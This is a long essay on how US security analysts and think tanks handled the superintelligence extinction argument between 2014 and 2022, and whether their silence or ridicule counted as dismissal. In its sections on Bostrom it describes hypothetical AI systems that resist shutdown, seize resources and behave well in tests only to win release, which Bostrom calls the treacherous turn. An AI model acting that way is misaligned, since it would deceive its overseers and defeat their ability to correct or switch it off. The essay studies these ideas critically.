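# How US Security Analysts Treated Superintelligence and AI Extinction Risk, 2014–2022

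## The extinction claim and the analysts who met it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The extinction claim, held by some philosophers and computer scientists, is that such a system could escape human control and end the human species. The claim had circulated in small circles for decades before the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Between 2014 and 2022, AI became a major subject for US security analysts, meaning the people who wrote for foreign-policy and defence think tanks and for the commissions and panels that advised the same officials. Most of them set the extinction claim aside.

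Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of AI a writer means. Narrow AI is a system skilled at one task or domain, such as a program that beats the world's best Go players and can do nothing else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. For example, the same program could learn to practise law and then, without being redesigned, learn to run a hospital. A superintelligence would be far more capable still, able for instance to invent more than all human laboratories combined. All the AI that armed forces operated in 2014 was narrow.

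### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom observes that people dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Machines that surpassed people in general intelligence would put people in the gorillas' position. He then argues that such machines could be built, and that things would probably go badly if they were.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, lists several routes to superintelligence that Bostrom considers: sped-up emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, and vast networks of people and machines. Bostrom thinks AI is the most likely route because software has advantages that brains lack. Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory. He does not think human genius is the upper limit of intelligence, and he thinks the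 gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. He says only that human-level machines have a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, based on expert opinion.

The next step in Bostrom's argument is self-improvement, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in the mid-1960s. Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is). While human engineers supply a constant effort against constant difficulty, growth is steady. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work on itself, so the effort grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth then compounds. A system that could add a tenth to its own ability every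 month would double its ability in about seven months and multiply it more than thirty times in three years. Bostrom allows that the takeoff might be slow, but he treats a fast or moderate one as a serious possibility. In that case, a single project could pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it from reaching its goals, a position he calls a decisive strategic advantage.

Other researchers disputed this step, and Brundage reports objections to different parts of the fraction. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many mental skills that many people improve separately, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that recalcitrance rises, because the complexity of the problems may grow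 exponentially and limit both machines and brains. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear instead of compounding, and if it rises faster, progress slows. Nobody in 2014 could measure either quantity. If Hanson or Bengio is right, the claim loses its most dramatic version, in which a single machine rapidly takes over the world, but a slower ascent would still leave open what very capable machines would do.

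Bostrom relies on two theses from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. These skills do not determine a system's goals, so a machine could be superb at planning and have no goal except to calculate the digits of pi. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, Bostrom argues, a highly intelligent machine might not act on them, because grasping them may take some faculty other than intelligence in his sense. He limits the thesis to which combinations are possible. It does not show that engineers could easily install any goal they liked, though he suspects that a simple goal like calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than human values.

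The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The pi machine, for example, will calculate more digits if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even without any fear of death. More computers also mean more digits, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy. Modest goals may not prevent this. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count for ever, and gather resources for the checks, so long as the extra effort had no downside for it. Bostrom attaches conditions that his summarisers sometimes leave out. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a system that has no rivals and has technology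 that makes resources easy to acquire. An agent among equals, or one with poor tools, might not benefit from expanding.

The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) published a careful reconstruction of the chapter in which Bostrom combines these ideas. The first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals nothing like ours, and would likely have reason to gather resources without limit. People consist of useful atoms and depend on resources that the machine could put to other uses. So it could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone, even without hating humanity. Because these steps rely on "may" and "could", they establish only that this outcome is possible. Bostrom's stronger suggestion, that catastrophe is the default outcome, also requires that people will fail to give the machine safe goals and fail to notice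 in time.

Bostrom argues that testing a system before release might not reveal that it is dangerous. In a passage of the book that also appears separately, as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which cars and military robots get smarter and have fewer accidents, until everyone concludes that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a general system in isolation, see it behave well, and release it. But a sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals would also behave well in the test, because good behaviour gets it released. Bostrom calls the later change of conduct the treacherous turn. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions accepted the logic but objected that, if good behaviour is compatible with hidden danger, no amount of testing could ever show that a machine is safe, and for all anyone knows a dangerous one already exists. This is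 a fair complaint against anyone who claims to be certain of doom. It has less force against someone who only wants precautions, since a weak test is a reason to look for a better one. The difficulty of testing still makes Bostrom's claim awkward for defence analysts, who are used to arguing from field trials and accident reports.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The public heard all this mostly from people more famous than Bostrom. In May 2014, two months before his book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an opinion article, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They pointed out that people would prepare if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They also wrote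 that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it, a distinction that matters for everything the security analysts wrote later.

On 24 October, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Another of his lines made headlines, as the title of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, suggests. In December Hawking, asked about the software that helped him speak, said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial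 intelligence could end mankind*, also included the view of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time, though he granted that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute had gathered researchers in Puerto Rico in early January. By 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, among them the founders of the AI company DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Bengio and the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The letter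 does not mention extinction and is much milder than the news stories around it. Its signatories asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls".

The document attached to it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015), went further. It listed autonomous weapons among the short-term questions and machines that surpass people in most cognitive tasks among the long-term ones. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared the long-term work to insurance. A household pays for fire cover without expecting a fire, and a modest research budget likewise needs only a non-negligible chance that such machines will arrive. This argument is harder to reject than Bostrom's because it does not depend on a fast takeoff or on any particular goal. It also justifies much less, since a reader could accept all of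 it and conclude that a few research grants were enough. Musk funded such grants almost at once. Stop Killer Robots (2015), the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, reported his gift of $10 million, and Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it was to go toward a centre under Bostrom.

### The analysts, their funders and their readers

A small group of institutions turns up again and again in the US debate on AI and security.

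| Institution | Founded | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | 1916 | Endowment, foundations, individual and corporate donors |
| RAND Corporation | 1948 | Mostly US government contracts, many from the armed services |
| Atlantic Council | 1961 | Companies, individual donors, US and foreign governments |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | 1962 | Companies, including arms makers; foundations; governments |
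| Belfer Center, Harvard | 1970s | University funds, private gifts, foundation grants |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | Foundations, defence and technology companies, governments |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | Chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy |

These analysts write for officials in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, congressional staff, and military officers on planning duty. People often move between the two groups during their careers. Robert Work went from running CNAS to being deputy secretary of defense in 2014. Ash Carter was secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017 and then directed the Belfer Center. Analysts do well by answering questions that officials have to decide soon and recommending actions that those officials have the power to take. A superintelligent machine that might exist in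 2050 fits this work poorly, however likely one thinks it is.

Sponsors also influence which subjects analysts study, as when an armed service pays for a study of unmanned aircraft. But funding alone cannot explain the analysts' silence on extinction risk from AI, because Open Philanthropy, which gave CSET its initial $55 million, was also one of the main funders of research on that risk.

The warnings reached Washington. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, held a panel on the question and published an account titled *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* Russell explained how hard it would be to specify the right goals for a machine when people cannot agree on their own values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that AI could be catastrophic if people handled it poorly.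 The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that safety work should begin at once but worried that talk of doomsday would dry up research funding.

### The Third Offset and the debate over autonomous weapons

For most security analysts, though, AI arrived as a Pentagon programme. American planners use "offset" for a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strengths. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s on precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. By 2014 Pentagon leaders believed that China and Russia were catching up in precision warfare. Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defense, announced the search for a third offset that November, three weeks after Musk's remarks at MIT, and Work became its main advocate. The Third Offset Strategy soon centred on AI and on teams of people and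 machines. The advisers who wrote JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) described AI as the strategy's key enabling technology, from which the United States sought an "asymmetric advantage over near-peer adversaries". (JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government.)

So the analysts' questions about AI were practical from the start. They asked which systems the Pentagon should buy, whether commanders could trust them, and how soon China would have them. By September 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, the question about China was crowding out the others. AI researchers were not well placed to add their own questions. Baum (2016) remarked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that computer science had less of a tradition of dealing with government than biology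 or nuclear engineering, and that high private salaries kept its experts out of public service.

The debate over autonomous weapons was already under way. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that its weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch and its allies began campaigning for a treaty ban, and diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva held their first expert meeting on the subject in May 2014, the month of the Hawking article. This debate was easy to confuse with the debate over AI extinction risk because both were about human control of machines and they shared some participants. But ban campaigners worry that a weapon will select and kill the wrong people because its makers gave it that power, while Bostrom worries about a system, not necessarily a weapon, that nobody can correct or switch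 off.

JASON's scientific advisers distinguished two senses of "autonomy". In the first, a machine follows complicated rules without a human operator at each step. Their examples were an experimental Navy jet that could land itself on an aircraft carrier, an unmanned ship that trails quiet submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that asks strangers for a password and can shoot those who get it wrong. JASON argued that none of these is "even a small step" towards the second sense, the ability to set goals of one's own. The advisers quoted both Hawking and Musk, and told the Pentagon that most computer scientists considered such claims of existential threat "at best uninformed".

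## What counts as dismissal

JASON's advisers at least told the Pentagon what they thought of the extinction claim. Other security analysts wrote about AI without mentioning it, or mentioned it only briefly. They were not necessarily dismissive. To dismiss a claim is to set it aside without a reason strong enough for the stakes, and a strong reason can be short. An astronomer who has computed an asteroid's orbit can explain in one sentence why it will miss the Earth. She would be dismissing the risk if her only reason were that asteroid impacts happen in films, even if she wrote a whole chapter about it.

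People use "dismissal" for five different kinds of behaviour, and each needs its own test.

| What the analyst does | When it amounts to dismissal |
|---|---|
| Silence: never mentions the claim | The analyst knew the claim, had occasion to address it and gave no reason for leaving it out |
| Ridicule: makes fun of the claim | No argument remains after the reader deletes the joke |
| Scoping out: declares the claim outside the study | The analyst's conclusions go beyond the limits of the study |
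| Deferral: grants that the risk may be real but wants no policy yet | The analyst names nothing that would end the wait |
| Reasoned disagreement: argues that the claim is false or very unlikely | The argument answers no premise on which the claim depends |

Silence is the hardest case to judge, because the evidence lies mostly outside the text. After the headlines of 2014 and 2015, anyone who wrote about AI for a living had probably heard the claim, and citations and acknowledgements can make that more certain. It is harder to establish whether a study had reason to address the claim. A useful test is whether the answer to the study's own question would change if the claim were true. The answer would change for a forecast of how AI will alter the world over thirty years, but not for a report on predicting engine failures in trucks.

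Silence is also poor evidence of what an analyst believed. In a transcript from CNAS (2020), Paul Scharre, who worked on AI at the think tank, recalled that not long before, people who talked about AI in Washington seemed to have watched too many science fiction films. He meant AI of any kind. If talk of drones and image recognition could sound silly, an analyst who privately took Bostrom seriously had a good reason to keep quiet.

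Scoping out a risk is normal and often sensible, since no study covers everything. It becomes a problem when an analyst studies only existing systems but writes a conclusion about "the risks of AI", which a busy official will read as a complete list. Deferral can also be sensible. The White House's 2016 report on AI, for example, treated worries about general AI as a long-term matter that should have little effect on current policy. But an analyst who defers a risk should say which date or technical milestone would change the advice and why waiting would do little harm, because deferral is otherwise hard to distinguish from dismissal.

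Reasoned disagreement can be wrong without being dismissive. For example, Bengio had doubts about runaway self-improvement, which Bostrom's fast takeoff depends on, and other people could check whether he was right. An appeal to what most experts think is weaker, and is a decent reason only if the experts have studied the claim.

### What a word search finds

Searching a document for "general", "superintelligence", "existential" and "extinction" can badly mislead a reader who wants to know whether it is silent on superintelligence and AI extinction risk. One example is *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez 2019), a proposed national AI strategy that the Atlantic Council published with a foreword by Ash Carter. In it, "general" appears in military ranks and in the name of the General Data Protection Regulation, but never in reference to general AI. "Superintelligence" and "extinction"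 do not appear. "Existential" appears twice, once in an endnote as part of the name of a research centre at Cambridge.

The other is in a passage about Bostrom. The search for "superintelligence" misses it because Nurkin and Rodriguez wrote "superintelligent machine". They explain that the problem of AI acting outside human intentions gets worse as AI becomes more intelligent. They then retell a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003, in which a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible destroys the world to do so. They call the challenge "acute, potentially existential".

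Nurkin and Rodriguez treat possible answers less satisfactorily. They quote Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said, "We would unplug Terminator if it showed up", and they mention that researchers at DeepMind had announced a "big red button" for stopping runaway AI. Schmidt's remark is more than ridicule, because even without the Terminator it contains the argument that people can switch a machine off. That is plausible for a malfunctioning weapon, which is what Schmidt was discussing, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off and may be clever enough to succeed. Nurkin and Rodriguez doubt that such assurances would comfort people who want to ban research on lethal autonomous weapons, but those people have a different worry from Bostrom's, and Nurkin and Rodriguez do not seem to notice that they have changed the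 subject.

This is muddled, but it is not a dismissal. On the next page, the paper says that even people who think the most profound risks to humanity are half a century away should act on the near-term ones. It adds that there is a "similarly urgent need" to understand and reduce the risks of the coming decades, so it does not defer them. It recommends more federal money for AI safety research and, earlier, reward functions that "align human intent and machine action". A reward function is the score that a system learns to maximise, and the paper-clip story is about what happens when someone chooses a bad one.

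A critic could still object that these passages fill only a few paragraphs of a paper more than seventy pages long, most of it about competition with China. The safety research that Nurkin and Rodriguez describe would help people judge whether an application is safe for its intended use, but it would not help much with a machine that behaves well only while people are testing it. They also write that moral judgments about AI should depend mainly on who uses it, how and for what purpose, which leaves little room for a danger that comes from the machine's own goals. The critic would be right that they gave the extinction claim a low priority, but they did not ignore it.

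The charge of silence is stronger against *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a CSET paper on how AI will affect competition between the United States and China. Neither a search for the four terms nor a reading of the whole text turns up anything about general AI, superintelligence or human extinction. Daniels and Chang almost certainly knew of the claim. They worked at CSET, whose main funder also paid for research on it. They thanked Helen Toner, a CSET colleague, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for comments on drafts. An endnote cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning.

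They also had reason to address it. They expect machines to replace human mental work over decades, with effects that may eventually match those of the Industrial Revolution, and they discuss where the United States and China might stand in twenty or thirty years, which is close to the mid-century date Bostrom had in mind. In an appendix, they retell how the mathematician John von Neumann was asked in 1948 whether machines could think. He replied that if his questioner could describe precisely what a machine could not do, he would build a machine to do it. Their most original idea is that AI may change what states want as well as what they can do. They never consider that the machines might have goals of their own, and they do not say why.

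By the test in the table, this is dismissal, though a mild case. Daniels and Chang begin by criticising analysts who treat AI as a simple race, partly because those analysts ignore the risk of accidents. They note that people often cannot tell how a deep learning model reaches its results, and they want a proper engineering discipline to manage the danger of relying on such models. They ask how Western institutions will cope with machines that can predict or shape people's preferences better than people can, a worry close to loss of control. They also describe the paper as a starting place for broader thinking. Still, an official who read it would learn that opaque machines cause accidents, but not that some researchers feared an accident from which nobody could recover.

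### Reports about adopting AI

The remaining two documents have narrower purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which CSIS published in November 2018, Sheppard and Hunter set out the steps for bringing AI into national security work, based on where the field "currently stands". Thales USA, the American arm of a French defence company, paid for the project, according to its web page, CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary from INFORMS (2019), a professional society for operations research, Sheppard and Hunter wanted agencies to train staff to implement AI, involve users while engineers are still designing the systems, and gather enough data for the systems to learn from.

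An analyst with this remit can leave out general AI without judging it, because whether the extinction claim is true has no bearing on how an agency should train its staff this year. Defense & Aerospace Report's *CSIS* (2018) quotes the study, in which Sheppard and Hunter write that AI remains "highly problem-specific and context-dependent" and that it is very hard to carry progress from one field to another. This was true of the systems of 2018. It becomes an argument against the extinction claim only if someone adds that AI will stay that way. A reader could easily add this without noticing, and so repeat a careful description of the present as a dismissal in another briefing.

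The Pentagon's AI strategy of February 2019, which the department published as a summary, is a plan. Nurkin and Rodriguez list its five aims:

- to deliver AI for key missions
- to spread it across the department from a common foundation
- to cultivate a leading AI workforce
- to work with companies, universities and allies
- to lead in military ethics and AI safety

They quote modest examples, in which software takes over "tedious cognitive or physical tasks" and commercial programs predict when an F-16 or a Bradley fighting vehicle will need repairs.

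The department knew of the extinction claim, since JASON had described it to the Pentagon two years earlier. But its officials probably had no occasion to discuss it in this document, where they were telling their own staff and suppliers what they would do with AI. Only the last of the five aims comes near the subject, and its wording is ambiguous, because "AI safety" can mean research on loss of control or checking that a targeting program works. JASON had also given the department a reason for setting the claim aside, and a plan need not repeat every piece of advice behind it. An omission from such a summary is best read as scoping out, and it shows very little about what officials considered in private.

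### An analyst with a five-year commission

Suppose that in 2018 an Army command pays an analyst to advise it on AI over the next five years. She has read Bostrom, but her report never mentions general AI or explains the omission. Whether this counts as dismissal depends on whether her assignment gave her reason to address the subject. It didn't, because even if human-level machines arrive by mid-century, as Bostrom thought possible, an army would be unlikely to notice anything by 2023. She should have added a sentence explaining this, but its absence is a small fault.

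The verdict changes if the five-year limit applies to the decisions she advises on rather than the events she forecasts. People who took the extinction claim seriously, such as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, wanted research to start long before the machines arrived. If the Army wants advice on its research budget until 2023, she has to consider whether it should fund some of that work. She may well decide against it, since the Army may be the wrong body to do it, but she should give her client a reason. She also needs a reason to leave future AI out of any recommendation whose effects will outlast her horizon. A weapon that enters service in 2023 may still be in use in 2050, and if she recommends it without discussing how AI might change by then, she has assumed that AI will not change much.

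If the client chose the five-year horizon, the client is responsible for what the report leaves out, but an analyst who chose it should be able to defend the choice. If every client asks for a five-year report, the claim may go unexamined for decades although no analyst has dismissed it. The people who commission research are then at fault, and nobody could detect this by reading the reports one at a time.

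### What a fair sample would need

Four documents chosen because they seem not to address the extinction claim cannot show how common that omission was. A fair sample would start from a fixed list of institutions, including advisory bodies such as the National Security Commission on AI, and use everything they published on AI between 2014 and 2022, or a random selection of it. Researchers would first have to identify the publications to which the extinction claim was relevant. Otherwise, many reports on topics such as aircraft maintenance would make the field look far more dismissive than it was.

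They would also need better search terms. The truncated term "superintelligen" would have caught the passage in Nurkin and Rodriguez, as would "Bostrom" and "paper clip". Some analysts discuss loss of control without using any of the expected words, so someone would have to read at least part of the sample in full. Two readers should classify each passage separately and report how often they agree, because telling deferral from reasoned disagreement often takes judgment.

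Without such a count, any claim about what most analysts did is an impression. It may be right, but it is likely to overstate how often they dismissed the risk, because critics remember and repeat a good joke about the Terminator, while hardly anyone quotes a qualified paragraph deep in a report.

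## The label "science fiction"

A security analyst who calls the extinction claim science fiction may mean that no superintelligent machine exists, which nobody disputes. The analyst may also mean that no such machine will ever exist, which is a strong prediction and needs an argument, or that the idea has a bad reputation because it comes from films and serious people leave it alone. Analysts rarely say which they mean, so a listener can mistake a true statement about present technology for a refutation of a prediction.

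Calling a risk "science fiction" also shifts the burden of proof. Others could argue with Bengio's doubts about runaway self-improvement, but an analyst who says "that's science fiction" commits himself to very little. The other person then has to start by explaining that she is not talking about the film.

### Selva's conundrum

The film was nearly always *The Terminator* (1984) or one of its sequels, in which a military computer network becomes self-aware and attacks humanity, partly by sending armed robots to hunt people down. The network and the robots are separate dangers, because even a stupid robot could pick its own targets, but it could not outwit its makers as the network does.

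General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the comparison respectable at the Pentagon, but he was talking about weapons. At a Brookings event in January 2016, transcribed as *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), his host, Michael O'Hanlon, asked him about unmanned vehicles. Selva replied that engineers could already build autonomous ones for land, sea and air, and that the hard question was whether to let them attack. He called this the "terminator conundrum". If a machine can kill and has artificial intelligence, he asked, how will anyone know "what's in the vehicle's mind", assuming it has one?

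O'Hanlon objected that a smart sea mine already does something similar, since it explodes when it detects a certain sound. Selva said that such a mine is robotic but not intelligent, because an engineer wrote its rule and testers know what it will do. He would let a weapon learn a target's signature for itself and then identify the target, as long as a person decided whether to attack.

This is a clear position on autonomous weapons. Selva's question about the vehicle's mind goes a little further, because he saw that people may be unable to predict a machine that learns its own rules. This is a milder form of Bostrom's worry about testing, and an analyst could have extended this concern from weapons to more capable systems. But Selva had given his audience a film to think about, and Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016), a trade-press report of the talk, carried a still of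 the robot army from the third *Terminator*.

Selva returned to the subject at CSIS on 25 August. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's news service, began with his own suggestion that the Terminator films, in which a network becomes self-aware, might not be so far-fetched. Selva's statements in the story are about other things, mainly that the United States would not build weapons that relieve human leaders of the decision to use force. Mulrine (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true. Seriously*, then attributed the remark about the films to Selva. Her Christian Science Monitor article reported him as saying that a self-aware military network attacking humanity was not too far-fetched, and that such a capability was "a decade or so away". *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), a report on the same event, gives the ten-year estimate for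 a weapon that can decide what and when to kill. Within days, a forecast about weapons had become a silly forecast of a machine uprising, attributed to a four-star general.

At Brookings, Selva had used the Terminator to represent a weapon that the Pentagon might one day be able to build, but at Georgetown University he used it for the kind of AI he wanted his audience to stop thinking about. According to the trade publication C4ISRNET, he said at Georgetown that general AI "is the T-1000", the shape-shifting robot of the second film, and described it as a self-aware machine that thinks it knows right from wrong. The real issue, he said, was whether someone would build narrow AI into a weapon that kills without human intervention.

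The confusion matters because an official who has heard the Pentagon's policy on killer robots may believe that it also answers Bostrom. Selva's rule that a person must make the decision to kill addresses the fear of autonomous weapons, but not the fear of a machine that outwits everyone. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that a superintelligence would not need "a Terminator-like body", because it could act through any electronic device within its reach, including laboratory equipment, and through the global economy.

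### Work's preface

Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon the year before, wrote the preface to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers. He argued that democracies need to set boundaries for AI, and that decades of science fiction had shaped how the public feels about it. He cited *Metropolis* (1927), in which a scientist's robot gains power over a city. He identified two common fears in this and later films and television, that intelligent machines will enslave us and that they will kill us, and added a third, that they will take our jobs. He wrote that these dystopian outcomes "need to be balanced" by visions of a future in which machines improve medicine, make cars safer and create wealth.

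A balanced view of benefits and harms can help people decide whether they want a technology, but not whether a prediction about it is true. Better medicine would not make people any less likely to lose control of a powerful machine, and it would be no use if everyone died. Work treats the fear of losing control as excessive pessimism, so he never has to ask whether it might be correct.

His choice of sources helps him do this. He cites a non-fiction book, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, for the fear about jobs, but cites *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* for the fear that machines will kill us, although Bostrom's book had been out for four years.

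Work's preface politely dismissed the idea of machines killing everyone. It attributed the idea to films and set it aside without giving a reason, in a guide to what every policymaker needs to know about AI. Work was writing about public opinion in that passage, and films probably did influence most of the public more than Bostrom did. The task force he co-chaired also planned to discuss the safe and responsible use of AI.

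### Novels and debate clubs

The bluntest version of the label came from outside the security world. In 2016 the White House science office asked the public for advice on AI, and Ryan Hagemann replied for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian policy group in Washington. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, wrote: "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He recommended that officials approach such scenarios with "dismissive skepticism" and avoid talking about them in public. (His introduction opens with a quotation about technology and magic that he credits to Isaac Asimov. It is by Arthur C. Clarke, another science fiction writer.)

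Apart from his references to novels and debate clubs, Hagemann makes several arguments, some of them reasonable. He says that general AI and superintelligence are unlikely to arrive soon, and that nobody knows whether a runaway AI is possible or can put a number on the risk. He points out that private groups such as OpenAI, then a non-profit, were already working on the problem. He fears that alarmed officials would regulate too early and delay benefits such as better diagnosis of autism.

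Hagemann's demand that the risk be quantified is the weakest part of his argument. He cites the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished quantifiable risk from unquantifiable uncertainty, but that distinction does not mean unquantifiable dangers are small. Hagemann also applies his standard unevenly. He says it is neither rational nor responsible to weigh imagined harms against benefits that have already begun to accrue, but he counts benefits that are still "on the horizon" in AI's favour.

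His footnotes are even harder to reconcile with the remark about debate clubs. He cites a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to support his claim that researchers were already thinking carefully about machine decisions. He also approvingly quotes the Future of Life Institute's call to support AI safety research. Both organisations were doing this work largely because they took the doomsday scenario seriously. Hagemann was therefore content for others to study the danger, as long as the government did not discuss it.

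### Testing the argument

Neither Selva, Work nor Hagemann set out the reasoning behind the label in full. Put together from the ways people used it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The idea that machines will destroy humanity comes from science fiction.
2. The people who warn about it are not experts in AI.
3. Therefore it does not deserve analysis.

Historically, the claim about fiction is half true, because novelists raised the idea first. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who fear that machines will overtake them, and Alan Turing cited it in a 1951 talk in which he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. When I. J. Good set out the idea of self-improving machines, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," Good (1966)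 added. But Turing and Good gave reasons of their own, and the strength of Bostrom's argument about goals and resources does not depend on fiction.

An idea's origin is useful evidence until there is other evidence. If a stranger predicts an earthquake and says he got the date from a novel, nobody needs to investigate. If a seismologist's measurements then point to the same date, it no longer matters that the date also appears in a novel.

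The best-known case of fiction that came true is the atomic bomb. As Ahmed recounts in *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?*, H. G. Wells imagined "atomic bombs" dropped from aeroplanes in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. He patented the idea but wanted the patent kept secret, later explaining that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German work on uranium.

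Anyone who refused to consider atomic weapons because they came from a novel would have been badly wrong. Expert opinion was no more reliable. According to the Nuclear Museum, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading a summary of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, criticised the idea of atomic power.

The case proves less than people who cite it tend to assume. Wells got the weapon wrong, since his bomb goes on exploding indefinitely, and Szilard's patent was wrong too. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that nobody had discovered fission in 1934, so Szilard had no element that would sustain his reaction. One of his schemes passed particles back and forth between carbon and beryllium and required bound pairs of neutrons, which no one had observed. Wellerstein thinks it was "completely reasonable"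 to dismiss the patent at the time. But when news of fission came, Szilard was ready because he had spent years thinking about what a chain reaction would do. If the comparison with superintelligence holds, it supports letting a few people work on the problem early, but it does not show that everyone who ignored them was foolish.

People also picked out Wells's correct prediction after it came true. He made plenty of wrong ones, and not only in novels. In a 1901 book of forecasts, he could not imagine a submarine doing much except suffocating its crew, according to Inverse's *When Submarines Were "Death Traps"*. Asimov wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, according to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top in 1953. Other science fiction ideas, such as moving to the Moon and travelling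 through time, have not happened.

A fair test of science fiction's predictions would choose the writers before counting their successes. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes one such test, in which the group Arb Research scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The paper's main finding about earlier attempts is that such records are hard to judge. Whatever the right figure is, most events in science fiction have not happened in reality, which is a good reason to give little credit to an idea supported only by stories.

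The claim about who gave the warnings fits the headlines of 2014 better than it fits the history. Hawking was a physicist and Musk ran companies, but Turing helped found computer science, and Hawking's co-author Russell also co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces the worry to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley. By its account, leading AI scientists brought the worry to public notice, and the philosopher David Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did.

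A better version of the objection is that most AI researchers did not share the worry, as JASON told the Pentagon. This is evidence, and an analyst with no time to read further could reasonably rely on it for a while. But expertise in building the AI of 2016 covers only part of Bostrom's argument. Whether a very intelligent system could have a trivial goal is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one, and nobody had ever built a superintelligence. Security analysts were not AI experts either, yet they still forecast how AI would affect the balance of power.

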